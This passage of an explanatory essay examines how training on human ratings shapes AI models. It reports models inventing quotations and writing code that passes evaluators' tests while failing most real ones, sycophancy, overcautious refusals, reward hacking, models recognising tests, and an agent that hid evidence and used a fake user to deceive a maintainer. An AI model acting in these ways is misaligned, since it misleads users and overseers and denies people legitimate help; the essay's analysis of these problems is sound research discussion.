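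The trained models made more convincing arguments for wrong answers. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were consistent. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model invented a quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. In one programming example, the model wrote a tidy program before training that passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, it wrote a tangled program that passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluators tried.

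Carelessness doesn't explain these results. Evaluators used all three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for 71 to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward used in training.

Time pressure matters more. An ordinary reader would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. The evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. The experiment therefore shows what happens when raters can't properly check an answer. An evaluator with an hour would surely have caught many of the invented quotations. But Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback in use comes from untrained people who spend a minute or so on it, and raters often can't check answers from today's models however long they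 take.

The experiment comes close to the test the fourth explanation calls for, comparing ratings with something the raters didn't judge. As predicted, the gap widened between how good the answers seem and how good they are. But correctness didn't clearly fall, so the experiment doesn't confirm the prediction that heavy training eventually makes the assistant worse. The models were also tiny by today's standards. A larger model might learn the task itself more easily, or it might learn to persuade more easily.

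### Sycophancy in newer models

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that sycophancy did not increase with each new generation. The average sycophancy score, where higher is worse, was 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. If training on ratings always made sycophancy worse, the score should have risen each time.

The rise in sycophancy from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 was modest, but with over 2,300 answers per generation, chance can't explain it. Cliff's delta between the two was 0.19, which means that in random pairs of answers, the one from 2.5 was more sycophantic 19 percentage points more often than the one from 2.0. Gemini 3.0 then returned to about the level of 2.0.

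The figures combine answers under several guardrail conditions, so they don't show only the models' default behaviour, and the generations differ in far more than how Google used ratings. The figures fit a simple story in which sycophancy increases, developers notice, and they reduce it again. But they don't show steady improvement, because Google apparently didn't reduce sycophancy below the level of Gemini 2.0 in the two generations that followed.

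### Helpful answers and harmless refusals

Developers also have to combine ratings that conflict. Refusing is often the least harmful reply to a dangerous request, but it is usually the least helpful reply to any request. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting workers' choices on the other.

Some of Anthropic's trained models became far too cautious. They might advise a user who expressed mild unhappiness to seek professional help. Anthropic's choice to have workers pick the *more* harmful reply probably contributed, because the training data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a good answer to a delicate question.

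Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Raters score three possible answers out of 10:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss toxic gases | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Lists products to keep apart, and what to do after an accident | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Adds the quantities that would produce the most gas | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |

The second answer is clearly the best, and it scores highest whenever helpfulness gets between about 22% and 86% of the weight, so the developer doesn't have to choose the weights precisely.

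Now suppose the harmlessness raters mark down any answer that names a toxic gas, so they give the second, sensible answer 3 instead of 8. Its average falls to 5.5, the same as the other two. If the developer gives harmlessness more weight, the refusal scores highest, and if helpfulness gets more weight, the dangerous answer does, so no choice of weights puts the sensible answer ahead. Crude ratings can therefore produce what looks like an unavoidable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

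*Safe RLHF* instead trains one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then looks for the most helpful answer within a limit on harm. If the minimum harmlessness score is 7, this method picks the sensible answer when the ratings are accurate. But when raters have marked the sensible answer down to 3, only the refusal qualifies. The method avoids trading one score against the other but can't correct an inaccurate harmlessness rating.

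Better ratings of refusals may be hard to get. In a fifth of the MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, people differed over which of two refusals was better. One rater may like a short, firm refusal, while another may want an explanation and some alternatives. The word "harmless" doesn't specify how to refuse, which is a small version of the problem in the third explanation.

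### Replacing the raters

Developers have tried to rely less on what people like. They reward results that a program can check, such as code passing its tests. They write rubrics that list what a good answer should contain. They also ask language models to grade answers, often against written principles like the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave.

Developers still take human preferences into account. OpenAI listed whether users like an answer among its considerations in 2025, and Anthropic and Meta both reported using preference data in 2026. None of the three companies' documents shows how much weight human preference has overall. The number of comparisons wouldn't show this either, because a small dataset can have a large influence if the developer weights its signal heavily. In the GPT-4o update, one added signal may have helped change the model's behavior.

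Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows that checkable rewards can help or harm, depending on what they check. When the researchers rewarded a model for being fully correct, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Rewarding it for passing two simple tests instead led people to approve more of its wrong programs. Both rewards were automatic and objective, but the second left out most of what the researchers wanted.

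In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls that the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases" and that OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot". Both models date from a period when companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical essay, argues that this kind of training can teach a model to pursue the reward itself, regardless of what its developers intended. If so, models trained without human ratings would still have an incentive to cheat, though not to flatter people.

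Written principles don't help unless something enforces them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update, and OpenAI concluded that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests. Rubrics are also limited, because they reward only what their authors thought to include. The invented quotation about open-access journals would have earned full marks on an item like "cites evidence".

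AI graders can read more than a tired person can, and they don't enjoy flattery, but a grader trained on human ratings may still have learned to reward it. Several graders may also make the same mistake. If each of three graders misses a flaw 20% of the time, all three miss it in $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of cases when their mistakes are independent, but in 20% when they all miss the same cases. A commenter on Leike's essay made this argument about using AI for alignment research. Human science corrects many of its errors because different groups make different mistakes, but a few closely related models may make the same ones.

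### Christiano's warning and a more hopeful view

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, thinks these repairs won't last long. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of AI taking over within three years was high. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano spoke as an insider, having recently joined the board of the foundation of OpenAI, the company that first used his method.

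His host, Geoffrey Hinton, shared the concern. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) summarises their view that RLHF is a temporary fix because it rewards an AI for getting a high score, not for genuinely helping people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested earlier in the year. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer got in the way, it hid evidence and used a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable.

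This behaviour is alarming, but it is weak evidence about preference ratings in particular. The agent was trying to complete a task, and nobody has shown that training on human choices taught it to invent an ally. The behaviour is better evidence for the broader worry that models will deceive people when deception works. Christiano's forecast also depends on how quickly AI becomes far more capable than people, which we can't determine from a study of ratings.

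Leike is more optimistic. His January 2026 essay predates Christiano's lecture but offers evidence for a reply to it. Anthropic has an AI agent try to provoke a model into misbehaving and a second model judge the results. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better behaved than the Claude 4 models released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Simple changes to the training data had reduced one kind of misbehaviour by AI agents to essentially zero.

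The audit could become a target if Anthropic keeps whichever changes improve the results. Leike considered one version of this problem, in which models behave well because they recognise a test. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, the model also became less misaligned. He concludes that test recognition played a fairly minor role, but says he can't speak for other companies' models. His finding eases the concern about one way of gaming the audit, but the best check would be a second audit that nobody had used to guide training.

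*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes.

Christiano and Leike disagree less about current methods than their conclusions suggest. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. Both expect the present approach to become unreliable when people can no longer do that, and both hope AI will help find a replacement. Leike thinks an AI that can be trusted to do research is close enough to make this likely, while Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

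Leike admits in his essay that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to supervise models better on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, and made little progress. This may be the most important part of the essay for ratings of helpfulness, because much of what people ask chatbots to do is also fuzzy, such as giving good advice about a quarrel. On those tasks, developers still have to rely on somebody's judgement of which answer is better, or on a model that has learned to imitate that judgement.
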